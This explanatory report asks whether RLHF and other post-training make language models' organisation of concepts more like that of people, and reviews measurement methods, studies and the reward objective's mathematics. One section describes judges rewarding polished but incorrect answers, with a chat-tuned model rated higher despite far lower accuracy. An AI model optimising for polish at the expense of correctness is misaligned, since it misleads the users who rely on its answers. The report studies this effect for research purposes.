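# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models' knowledge more like that of humans?

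## What is being claimed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it late in training, when the model can already write fluently on almost any subject, to turn the model into an assistant whose answers are helpful, polite and safe. The method became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022.

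Some cognitive scientists think that RLHF unintentionally makes language models more like people, while others think it makes them less so. They disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the dispute arises because they mean different things by "human-like" and because RLHF is only one of several stages a model goes through before release.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a base model to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it, using a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The model's score depends only on how much probability it gave to the token that came next, not on whether the text is true or helpful. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the base model's weakness as an objective mismatch, because the model has learned the statistics of language but its users want it to carry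 out tasks.

All training after that point is called post-training. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses requests paired with good answers. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only its predictions of the answer are scored. It therefore learns to reply to users rather than write like them. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later assistants, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. For Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million, most of them generated by other language models.

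Preference training works on whole answers. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the best one. In RLHF proper, the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these choices so that it gives high scores to the kind of answer the judges preferred. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

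RLHF rewards a model for giving answers that a judge prefers to the alternatives, even if those answers are incorrect or unlike anything an ordinary person would have said. Developers also use AI models as judges, and according to Lambert, the mix of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown. This weakens any argument that relies heavily on the word "human" in RLHF.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests, rather than on preferences. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts for this. DeepSeek then used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, compared with 2.8 million for the base model, and reinforcement learning's share of computing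 has kept growing at the leading laboratories. Developers also repeat and reorder the training stages, so two "post-trained" models may have been trained quite differently.

Lambert gives an example of what the whole sequence does. The prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues with George W. Bush, adds that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida and John McCain a senator from Arizona, and then moves on to an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made from that model, replies that George W. Bush was president in 2006, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

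Both models name the right man. The fact was already in the base model, and post-training changed how the model uses it. Because the two models share a base, they form a matched pair, the cleanest available comparison for studying post-training. Much of the dispute is about whether concepts are also already in the base model, with post-training changing how the model uses them.

### Knowledge structure

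Knowledge structure is the pattern of relations among concepts: which are close, which form categories, and which call others to mind. For example, people asked to arrange things by similarity will put a lizard near a snake, and a hammer near a saw but far from both animals. With enough items, the arrangement shows groups such as animals and tools, and smaller groups within them, such as snakes, lizards and crocodiles.

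The pattern does not depend much on how one asks. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that the same relations appear when people name things, sort them, list their features or rate their similarity. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, checked this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used lists of features from Belgian students working in Dutch and, some two decades later, had Americans either rate pairs of items for similarity or pick which of two items was more like a third. Each method produced a map of the distances between items. For any two of the three maps, the distances in one accounted for between 72 and 96 per cent of the variation in the other. This stability is the reason for treating the map as part of what people know and not as a by-product of the questionnaire.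 It also means that there is a fairly definite structure for models to match.

People can know the same facts but organize them differently. A botanist and a cook may know all the same things about tomatoes, yet the botanist groups them with berries and the cook groups them with onions. Similarly, a language model could in principle pass a zoology exam while grouping animals by how often they appear in the same news stories. Organizing knowledge the same way also doesn't require sharing values. Two people can agree that a snake is more like a lizard than like a dog, but disagree about whether to kill a snake in the garden.

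### Three claims and a rival

*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (2024), by Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, states the hypothesis most plainly in its title. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) give a rationale in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*. They argue that children learn to talk both by listening and from other people's responses, such as a nod when someone understands them or a question when someone doesn't. A base model is exposed to language but gets no such responses. They therefore treat RLHF as "idealized language feedback", which moves the model towards what a community of speakers expects.

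But "more human-like" covers at least three claims, and they can come apart.

**Post-training reorganises the model's concepts.** On this reading, post-training changes how the model internally relates a concept such as "lizard" to other concepts. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* that post-training brings models' representations closer to those of humans. However, they inferred the representations from the models' answers to similarity questions rather than from activity inside the networks. They had a decent reason, since nobody has a general method for finding which part of each network to compare, but answers alone cannot show that the internal representations have changed. Their main comparison also concerns instruction tuning, so it does not show that RLHF has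 the same effect.

**Post-training makes an existing organisation of knowledge easier to elicit.** A base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because questions often appear in lists. If asked whether a lizard is more like a snake or a hammer, it could also produce more questions instead of an answer. That failure would not show whether the model represents lizards as more similar to snakes than to hammers.

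Zhou and colleagues proposed the general form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities before post-training, which then teaches them what format to answer in. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and ask how short that program can be when it has access to a model's weights. No procedure can compute the true minimum, so they report the shortest programs they could find. With a base model, reaching the best available performance on mathematics, translation or instruction following typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while the post-trained version reduced the length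 by several orders of magnitude. Extending this result to knowledge structure is a reasonable guess, but none of the tasks tests similarity among concepts.

A model's answers can fail to reflect what it represents internally. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the internal states of base and post-trained models. In every model, the probes could tell almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true. Several base models did not use that information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. The models' internal states also contained information about whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but post-training made their answers about authorship worse on average. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed how the models used their representations to answer, though in several cases the representations changed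 too.

Lambert doubts that the superficial alignment hypothesis holds in general. He thinks elicitation describes light post-training well enough, but that it fits frontier models less well as reinforcement learning takes up more of their training. If he is right, the answer to this report's question may differ between older and newer models.

**Post-training brings answers closer to those of the average person.** This claim is only about a model's answers, not how it produces them. Matching people's answers includes matching their mistakes. Many speakers mistakenly follow "the dog with the cats" with "are" instead of "is", so a model that never does this is better at grammar but less like them. The average can also hide disagreement. If half of a group classes tomatoes as fruit and the other half as vegetables, a model that always says "fruit" gives a normal answer but doesn't reflect the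 split.

These claims are easy to confuse. A model's answers may move towards people's while its map stays the same, simply because the model has learned to answer the question at all. If a base model's map is unlike ours, making it easier to elicit will move the answers further from people's. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues write that RLHF amplifies latent potential and does not create new behaviour, which puts them nearer to the elicitation claim, although their theory of feedback might seem to require reorganisation.

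The rival hypothesis is that post-training makes models less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) defend it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They reason that a base model learns to predict what people write, and people are hasty, biased and inconsistent. Post-training aims at correct or pleasing answers, so it may well overwrite the errors and the variety. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) makes a related argument about prose. Developers select instruction and preference data for polish, structure and appeal to raters, which gives a far narrower range of text than the web. Binz and colleagues are concerned with how well a model predicts what people do in experiments, so their hypothesis directly contradicts the claim about answers. Even if it is true, it doesn't settle whether post-training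 changes the models' concepts.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

The literature is harder to follow because it uses "alignment" in two senses. In AI safety, the word means that a model acts in accordance with human preferences and values, while in cognitive science it means similarity. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) defines representational alignment as the degree to which the internal representations of two systems, whether brains or machines, agree, and notes that researchers often measure it by comparing similarity judgements. Binz and colleagues use "behavioral alignment" for similarity of behaviour and add a footnote distinguishing it from the safety sense. Chaudhari and colleagues combine the two senses, describing alignment with human objectives as the challenge of getting models to show human-like qualities.

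A model can be similar to humans without behaving well, and it can behave well without being similar to them. A model that predicted exactly how a gambler will lose his savings would be very similar to the gambler, but nobody should take its advice. A model could also refuse every harmful request and still categorize things in ways people wouldn't, such as grouping lizards with hammers. "Resemblance" is a safer word for the similarity because it doesn't imply good behavior.

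*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a machine that uses different concepts is liable to misjudge what they want. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) suggests, more tentatively, that human-like representations could at least prepare a model for more targeted work on its values. In both arguments, shared concepts help bring about shared values. RLHF starts with values, by rewarding the answers that judges prefer, and neither argument gives a reason to expect this to make a model's concepts more like those of humans.

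Researchers have looked for resemblance between language models and people in judgements of how similar everyday objects are, recordings of brain activity, word-by-word reading times, word associations, the variety of answers across models, and large collections of people's behaviour in psychology experiments. They have also looked for it across successive generations of GPT models.

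## How is the structure of knowledge measured in people and in models?

People can't describe how their own concepts are organised, so psychologists infer it from their answers to many small questions, such as whether lizards have tails or whether a lizard is more like a snake or a hammer. Language models can answer the same questions, so researchers can give them the same tests. Researchers can also record the numbers inside a model while it works, in far more detail than they can record activity in a human brain.

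### Three ways of asking

In feature listing, participants read a word and write down whatever they think is true of the thing it names, such as that it has a tail, lays eggs or likes the sun. Researchers then merge answers that differ only in wording and build a table with a row for each concept and a column for each feature. Suresh and colleagues compared tools and reptiles using lists from the Belgian university KU Leuven, where 1,003 people each listed about ten features for each of six to ten words.

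At this stage the table leaves out much of what people know. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* that most participants list a long neck for giraffes and swans but for little else. When asked directly, however, most agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have long necks too. Careful studies therefore add a verification step, in which raters answer yes or no for every combination of concept and feature. At Leuven, four raters judged hundreds of thousands of combinations.

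In the 2025 project, Suresh and colleagues used language models to check which of about 8,200 features were true of each of 786 concepts, a total of more than six million combinations. FLAN-T5 XXL, an instruction-tuned model from Google, checked every combination, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rechecked those it had marked as true. This raised the average number of features per concept from about 20 to about 700. To test whether the extra features were meaningful, the researchers looked for questions on which the short and long lists led to different answers. For example, an accordion was closer to a geyser than to a flute on the short lists, but closer to the flute on the long ones. The majority of people agreed with the long lists on 86 per cent of 1,424 such questions. The 2023 paper *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* had similarly found that machine-verified lists better explained how similar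 people judge distantly related things to be.

So verification recovers knowledge that people have but don't volunteer. Models seem better at checking features than at thinking them up. *Human-machine cooperation for semantic feature listing* (2023) warns that lists written by language models contain significant errors, and the features that GPT-3 gave for an anvil included wings. Lists that models have completed are also a doubtful standard for judging whether models resemble people, because models helped to write them.

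Researchers turn the table into a map by comparing its rows. For yes-or-no features, the cosine similarity of two concepts is the number of features they share, divided by the square root of the product of their feature totals. If lizards and snakes have four features each and share three, the similarity is 3/4 and the distance is 1/4. Multidimensional scaling then assigns each concept a position in a few dimensions (three, in the study of tools and reptiles) so that the positions reproduce all these distances as closely as possible.

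Pairwise rating is more direct. Participants see two words and rate their similarity from 1, "extremely dissimilar", to 7, "extremely similar". Researchers treat higher ratings as shorter distances between concepts. In the 2023 study, ten people each rated all 435 pairs of 30 concepts. The scale is hard to use consistently, because each participant has to decide what a 4 means and apply that standard to hundreds of pairs, whether they are comparing two snakes or a snake and a shovel. Even so, the ten raters agreed almost perfectly.

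The triplet task does not use a rating scale. Participants see a target word and choose which of two other words is more similar to it in meaning. Thirty concepts allow 12,180 such questions, and 18 people each answered 200 drawn at random. An algorithm then places the words as points in space so that, for as many questions as possible, the chosen word is closer to the target than the rejected one. The researchers kept back a tenth of the answers to test this map. It correctly predicted 75 per cent of them, which is also how often one participant agreed with another, so a better map could have improved little on this.

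In a variant of the task, participants see three items and pick the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used this version with 1,854 objects and explains why the third item matters. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third item is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Random triplets therefore test each object in many contexts. They also remove the need to test every possible triplet. The 1.45 million in that dataset were just over one in a thousand of those possible. The collection later grew to 4.7 million judgements. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues gave the same task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision and turned the answers into maps with 66 dimensions, many of them recognisable, such as "animal-related".

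### Reading vectors or asking questions

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network revises based on the surrounding text. Researchers can record the vectors for "lizard" and "snake" and calculate the distance between them without asking the model any questions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applied this method to Meta's Llama 3 70B and used its vectors to predict people's similarity judgements and odd-one-out choices.

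Reading a model's vectors directly avoids the risk that it will misunderstand a question, but researchers have to decide which vectors to read. A model with 32 layers has 32 vectors for "lizard" in every sentence that contains the word. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can affect the results. They read vectors for 5,000 common nouns from eight instruction-tuned models, and also had the models choose related words. When the vectors came from a prompt that focused on the word, such as a question about its meaning, they matched the models' choices best about 30 per cent of the way through the network. When the researchers averaged each word's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences, the best match came about 72 per cent of the way through.

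Asking questions avoids that decision and works on models whose developers keep the internals secret. Studdiford and colleagues also argue that it is fair, because when people and models take the same test, a difference between them is less likely to come from how the researchers built the two maps. But a base model that responds with more questions instead of an answer will get a disordered map, even if its vectors are well organized.

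Researchers can check how far a model's answers reflect its internal vectors, which they can't do with people. Schiekiera and colleagues gave each of their eight models two tasks, with more than 17 million trials in all. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a word with 16 others and had to pick the two most related to it. In the free-association task, it saw the word alone and produced five associates. Maps built from the forced choices correlated with the distances between the models' vectors at 0.43 on average, compared with 0.18 for maps built from free association. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that forced choice makes a model compare every word with every other, while free associations scatter over an open vocabulary, so two related words may share few answers.

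A correlation of 0.43 means that a model's answers partly reflect its vectors but miss much of what is in them. The average of the other seven models' vectors predicted how a model arranged words internally better (0.74) than the model's own answers did. This suggests that these models share much of their internal arrangement, and that each model's answers add noise or draw on something else. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training strengthens the link between vectors and answers.

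### Comparing two maps

Once researchers have a map for people and a map for a model, they need to measure how well the two agree. They can't compare the maps directly, because a model's vectors may have 4,096 dimensions and the human map three, and no dimension in one need correspond to any in the other.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gets round this by comparing distances. Researchers tabulate the distance between every two concepts in each map, then correlate the two tables. Neuroscientists developed the method to compare brains with one another and with computer models, and *Representational geometry* explains that it is appealing because nobody has to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit of a network. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens it to comparing the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, whose layouts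 could be alike even though São Paulo is vastly bigger.

Here is an invented example with four concepts, which make six pairs. The numbers are distances.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| lizard–snake | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| hammer–saw | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| lizard–hammer | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| lizard–saw | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| snake–hammer | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| snake–saw | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| **Pearson correlation with people** | | **0.31** | **0.97** |

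The Pearson correlation is 1 when two columns rise together along a perfect straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Model A hardly separates animals from tools, so its low score of 0.31 seems right. Model B scores 0.97, but it separates animals from tools and captures no differences among the four cross pairs. People in this example see a snake as closer to a hammer than to a saw, perhaps because snakes and hammers are both long and thin to hold, and model B misses this. It still scores high because most of the variation in the human column comes from the gap between the first two rows and the last four.

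A hypothetical model C gives the four cross pairs exactly the distances people give them, but places members of the same category farther apart, with distances of 5 for lizard–snake and 6 for hammer–saw. Its distances have a correlation of 0.96 with people's. If further training turned model C into model B, the correlation would rise slightly even though the model would lose all the finer distinctions it had shared with people. A higher correlation after post-training could therefore come from sharper categories alone.

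Two measures of similarity may correlate across a whole set of objects simply because both separate the same broad categories. One way to check is to calculate the correlation again within each category. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* did this when comparing people's judgements with activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that responds to objects. The two agreed across the whole set and within most of the categories, but there was no evidence of agreement within human faces, animal faces or animal bodies.

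People's judgements are fairly categorical too, like model B's. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* reports that a model built only from category labels almost fully explained how similar people judged objects to be. Getting the categories right is therefore a large part of resembling people, but it isn't evidence that a model resembles them in other respects.

Procrustes R² compares positions instead of distances. Its name comes from the bandit in Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his guests to fit his bed. The procedure rotates, scales and shifts the model's map until it lies as close as possible to the human one, and then measures how far each concept still is from its human position:

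R² = 1 − (residual error ÷ total variation in the human map)

The residual error is the sum of the squared distances that remain after fitting. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances from each concept's position on the human map to that map's centre. A perfect fit gives 1, and a model map that fits no better than placing every concept at the centre gives 0.

A model can have a high R² even if it doesn't distinguish a lizard from a snake. Suppose people place lizard at 0, snake at 2, hammer at 8 and saw at 10 on a one-dimensional map. The centre is 5, so the total variation is 25 + 9 + 9 + 25 = 68. A model puts both animals at one point and both tools at another. Stretching and shifting the model's map to fit people's as closely as possible puts the animals at 1 and the tools at 9. Each concept is then 1 away from where people put it, so the residual error is 4 and R² is 1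 − 4/68, or 0.94.

Switching measures therefore doesn't solve the problem. In their study of 77 models, Studdiford and colleagues found that Procrustes R² and RSA gave closely related results. They also found that instruction-tuned models placed members of the same category closer together and different categories further apart. This same change could raise a model's score, as it does for model B.

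Comparing internal vectors can make different systems look alike or similar systems look different. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two different systems for classifying objects can easily get a high RSA score. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes pairs of networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even, but whose vectors were less similar to each other than to those of a network doing something simpler. The simpler features took up more room in the vectors and so dominated the comparison. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that, in simple linear networks, similar vectors reliably indicate similar function only if constraints on the networks' solutions leave one possible pattern of similarities. Otherwise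 the correlation can rise and fall while the network keeps computing the same thing.

### Whether the tasks agree

A model can match people on one task by using a shortcut suited to that task. For example, it might do well on triplets by choosing whichever word appears more often near the target in ordinary text, but that would not help it decide whether an alligator has wheels. If a model draws on a single body of knowledge for all its answers, its feature lists, ratings and triplet choices should produce much the same map. Agreement across tasks is a stricter test than a match on one, because a shortcut would have to work for all three and produce the same map each time.

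In 2023, Suresh and colleagues applied this test to people and GPT-3. People passed. The squared Procrustes correlation between their maps, which can be read like R², was 96 per cent for features and triplets, 84 per cent for features and ratings, and 72 per cent for triplets and ratings.

GPT-3 did the same three tasks. It listed features for each of the 30 concepts five times, then answered yes or no for every combination of a concept and one of the 580 features it had generated. It also answered the same triplets as the human participants and rated all 435 pairs of concepts. The table gives the percentage of variation in each human map that each GPT-3 map explained.

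| GPT-3's map | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From features | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| From triplets | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| From ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

GPT-3's concepts would have looked very human in a test of features alone but very unlike people's in one that used only ratings. GPT-3's maps also agreed poorly with one another, and its ratings explained less than half of the variation in either of its other two maps. Suresh and colleagues concluded that the model may have no stable conceptual "core" of the kind many psychologists attribute to people. They point out that in a network like GPT-3, the vector for a word depends on the text around it, so a new task may produce a somewhat different arrangement of concepts.

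The results could also mean that GPT-3 had a reasonably stable map but used the seven-point rating scale poorly. Its maps from features and triplets explained 72 per cent of each other's variation, as much as the weakest pairing of human maps, and nearly all the inconsistency came from the ratings. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering brought their maps closer to people's, which would fit this explanation, but it made only some models more consistent across tasks.

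FLAN-T5 XXL is a stronger example of the same problem. The map from its ratings didn't even separate living things from tools, and when asked whether a shovel was more like an alligator or a spanner, it chose the alligator. Yet Suresh and colleagues later used this model to verify features because, when given two worked examples, it matched people's unanimous judgements better than any other open model they tried. It evidently had plenty of information about what alligators and spanners are like, but didn't use it when rating similarity. Low agreement across tasks shows that something is wrong, but not whether the problem is in the model's knowledge or in how the model uses it.

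Human agreement also has limits, and the 2023 study used concepts that made agreement easier. Of its 435 pairs, 225 paired a tool with a reptile or amphibian, so any map that separated the two groups was bound to do fairly well. This makes GPT-3's 14 per cent look worse. People's maps agree less across a wider range of concepts. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* compared two sets of human feature lists for 415 concepts and found a correlation of 0.62 between their tables of similarities, even though both sets came from the same kind of task.

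The study can't isolate the effect of post-training, because it didn't compare any model with its own base model. FLAN-T5 XXL was instruction-tuned. Suresh and colleagues describe their GPT-3 model as the "DaVinci variant", and the sample answers they print come from davinci-002 and davinci-003. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI made davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and davinci-003 with RLHF. FLAN-T5 XXL and GPT-3 also differ in size, design and training data, so little can be learned about tuning by comparing them. The study shows at most that post-training, as companies did it in 2022, was not enough to make a model's answers consistent across tasks.

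Newer models may no longer have this problem. The current version of *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tests eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on emotions instead of objects. People and models read 270 short scenarios, each meant to evoke one of 15 emotions, and answered 17 questions about each scenario, such as how pleasant the situation was. From these ratings, the researchers ranked the questions by how well they separated each pair of emotions. They also asked people and models directly which questions separated each pair. The two rankings correlated at 0.55 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most consistent model, and at 0.06 for people, which is indistinguishable from zero.

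That reverses the 2023 result, though the two tests aren't equivalent. People differ far more over emotions than over reptiles, and the human ratings pool several participants who each saw only 30 of the scenarios, whereas each model rated all of them. Still, it is hard to maintain that a model's answers must become inconsistent when the form of the question changes. The result also shows that consistent answers need not resemble people's, since the models here were less like people partly because they were so consistent.

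The models' ratings also separated the emotions more sharply than people's did, much as in model B. A simple classifier that predicted the emotion from the 17 ratings scored 0.26 out of 1 on the human data and between 0.63 and 0.80 on the models'. To find the source of this sharper separation, the researchers followed the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 family of models through training. After the initial training on web text, the emotions were less clearly separated in the Olmo models' ratings than in people's. The largest change came with mid-training, a further round of text prediction on reasoning-heavy material before any post-training. Instruction tuning and the later stages made the models more decisive about which number to give but barely changed the separation between emotions.

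## Why might human feedback change how a model organises knowledge?

RLHF has a precise mathematical goal, and the formula shows how training on human preferences can make a model's answers less like people's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a version of it that amounts to this:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, π, gives that answer to that prompt. The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer, averaged over many prompts and the model's own answers to them. The starting model, π_ref, has normally already been instruction-tuned. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the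 new model gives more probability to answers that the starting model would rarely have given. β (beta) sets how heavily training penalises that movement, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, even if that means a lower reward.

The rewards come from raters' choices. Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer B to answer A depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. They expect raters to choose B half the time when the rewards are equal, and 73 per cent of the time when B's reward is one unit higher.

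This goal has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. So an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward ÷ β). Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this formula, so DPO and RLHF have the same ideal endpoint.

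Suppose that people asked whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable say "vegetable" 60 per cent of the time and "fruit" 40 per cent, and that the starting model gives the two answers in the same proportions. Suppose also that raters who see both answers prefer "fruit" by one unit of reward, because they remember that botanists call a tomato a fruit, and that β is 0.5.

| | A: "vegetable" | B: "fruit" |
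|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| exp(reward ÷ β) | 1 | 7.39 |
| Starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) | 0.60 | 2.96 |
| New probability (after dividing by 3.56) | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The model now says "fruit" 83 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of people would. The raters gave their honest preferences and the model learned them correctly. The gap arises because people often rate highly an answer that they wouldn't have given themselves. Rafailov and colleagues want this to happen. They write that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't repeat it as true half the time.

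The size of the shift depends on β. With β at 2, "fruit" would rise only to 52 per cent, and with β at 0.1 it would pass 99.9 per cent. With no penalty, the best policy is to give the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They treat the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. That evidence reflects which answers raters like, but not how often people give them.

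The example assumes that the starting model already matches people. If training on web text had led it to produce "fruit" only 10 per cent of the time, the same rewards would have raised that to 45 per cent, close to the human figure. Preference training can correct a model that starts out unlike people, but it would match the human figure only by luck.

The formula also has no term for the model's internal vectors. A model could reach 83 per cent by moving its concept of a tomato towards berries and away from onions, or by leaving the concept where it was and learning to give the botanist's answer to such questions. Both would earn the same reward, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether RLHF reorganises concepts.

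### Reasons to expect more resemblance

People's preferences carry information about how they organise things. Someone who needs to open a tin of paint and has no screwdriver will prefer an answer that suggests a spoon handle to one that suggests a hammer, even though hammers and screwdrivers are both tools. The choice shows which kind of similarity mattered, and a reward model fitted to enough of these choices might learn the pattern. This is one way that human feedback, which Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues compare to the feedback a child receives, could affect a model's concepts.

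But human feedback provides limited information. Each comparison supplies at most one bit about two whole answers, which may differ in tone, length and accuracy as well as relevance. Raters also disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68 per cent in an early project on summarising text and 72 per cent for InstructGPT, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. The base model has also already learned from a vast amount of text by people who know what spoons and hammers are used for.

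Instruction tuning provides a better argument, because it can teach a model to use what it already represents. The gain can be large. Several base models represented Laubrock's negated statements correctly but misjudged whether they were true. The base versions of Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute, answered "false" to almost all of them. Laubrock scored how well the answers separated true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 4.54 is perfect. A negative score means that the model answered "true" more often for false statements than for true ones. Instruction tuning raised Apertus from −0.88 to 4.54 and OLMo 2 from 0.80 to 3.36.

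A probe trained on simpler statements tracked whether a city and a country belonged together and ignored the word "not", so it would have classified a sentence like "Paris is not in France" as true. This suggests that the base models had been doing something similar. A base model comparing a lizard with a snake might have the right information but answer from something cruder, such as how often the two words occur together. Instruction tuning could correct that.

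Human feedback could also teach the model to use its knowledge badly. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to label human writing as AI and AI writing as human. A little data changed which features the model relied on, and those features didn't suit every kind of text.

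### Pressure towards correct, polished and uniform answers

Raters who can recognise a correct answer will usually reward it, which makes a model's knowledge less like that of people, who are often wrong. Raters who can't may reward polish instead. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On a test of school mathematics, the chat-trained copy got 14.7 per cent of the answers right and the maths-trained copy 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the chat-trained copy's answers 84 per cent of the time. That judge was a model, but human raters in a hurry could make the same mistake.

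Raters' preference for predictable answers can make a model less like people. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness and found that raters tended to score the more predictable answer, as measured by a base model, as more helpful. They model part of the reward as a constant, α, times the logarithm of the answer's starting probability. Putting this into the solution above raises every starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If α and β are both 0.5 and the raters have no other preference, the power is 2, and the 60/40 split over tomatoes becomes 69/31. The model now gives the majority's answer more often than people do, so it may look more like the typical person while underrepresenting the minority.

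RLVR can narrow a model's answers too. If two correct answers both score 1, the formula preserves the ratio between their starting probabilities, so the rarer one stays just as rare relative to the other. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with equal rewards or a small β, both common in practice, the ideal endpoint tends to have a single peak. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), RLVR improved a Tülu model's results on competition mathematics when it had 16 attempts at each problem but worsened them when it had 256, presumably because the model kept trying the same few approaches.

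The effect of instruction tuning on variety is less predictable. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models start out more varied than the writing they should imitate and others less varied, and supervised fine-tuning can bring both closer to it. But in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), instruction-tuned models were more confident than their base models on every benchmark, without a consistent gain in accuracy. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer poorly matches a group of people who disagree.

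However, models may still be able to produce much of the variety that post-training removes from their default responses. When Zhang and colleagues asked post-trained models for several responses, each with a probability, instead of a single response, the models' creative writing recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

### How deep does post-training go?

We might expect a model's concepts to survive post-training largely intact, because post-training uses far less data and computing than pretraining and the KL penalty discourages large changes.

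Both reasons are weaker than they seem. Lambert reports that a single experiment on scaling up reinforcement learning can now take 100,000 GPU hours, about two thirds of what DeepSeek used on reinforcement learning for R1. The penalty compares the model with its instruction-tuned predecessor, so it doesn't undo changes that instruction tuning already made to the base model. It also compares only the probabilities the two models give to answers and doesn't compare their vectors.

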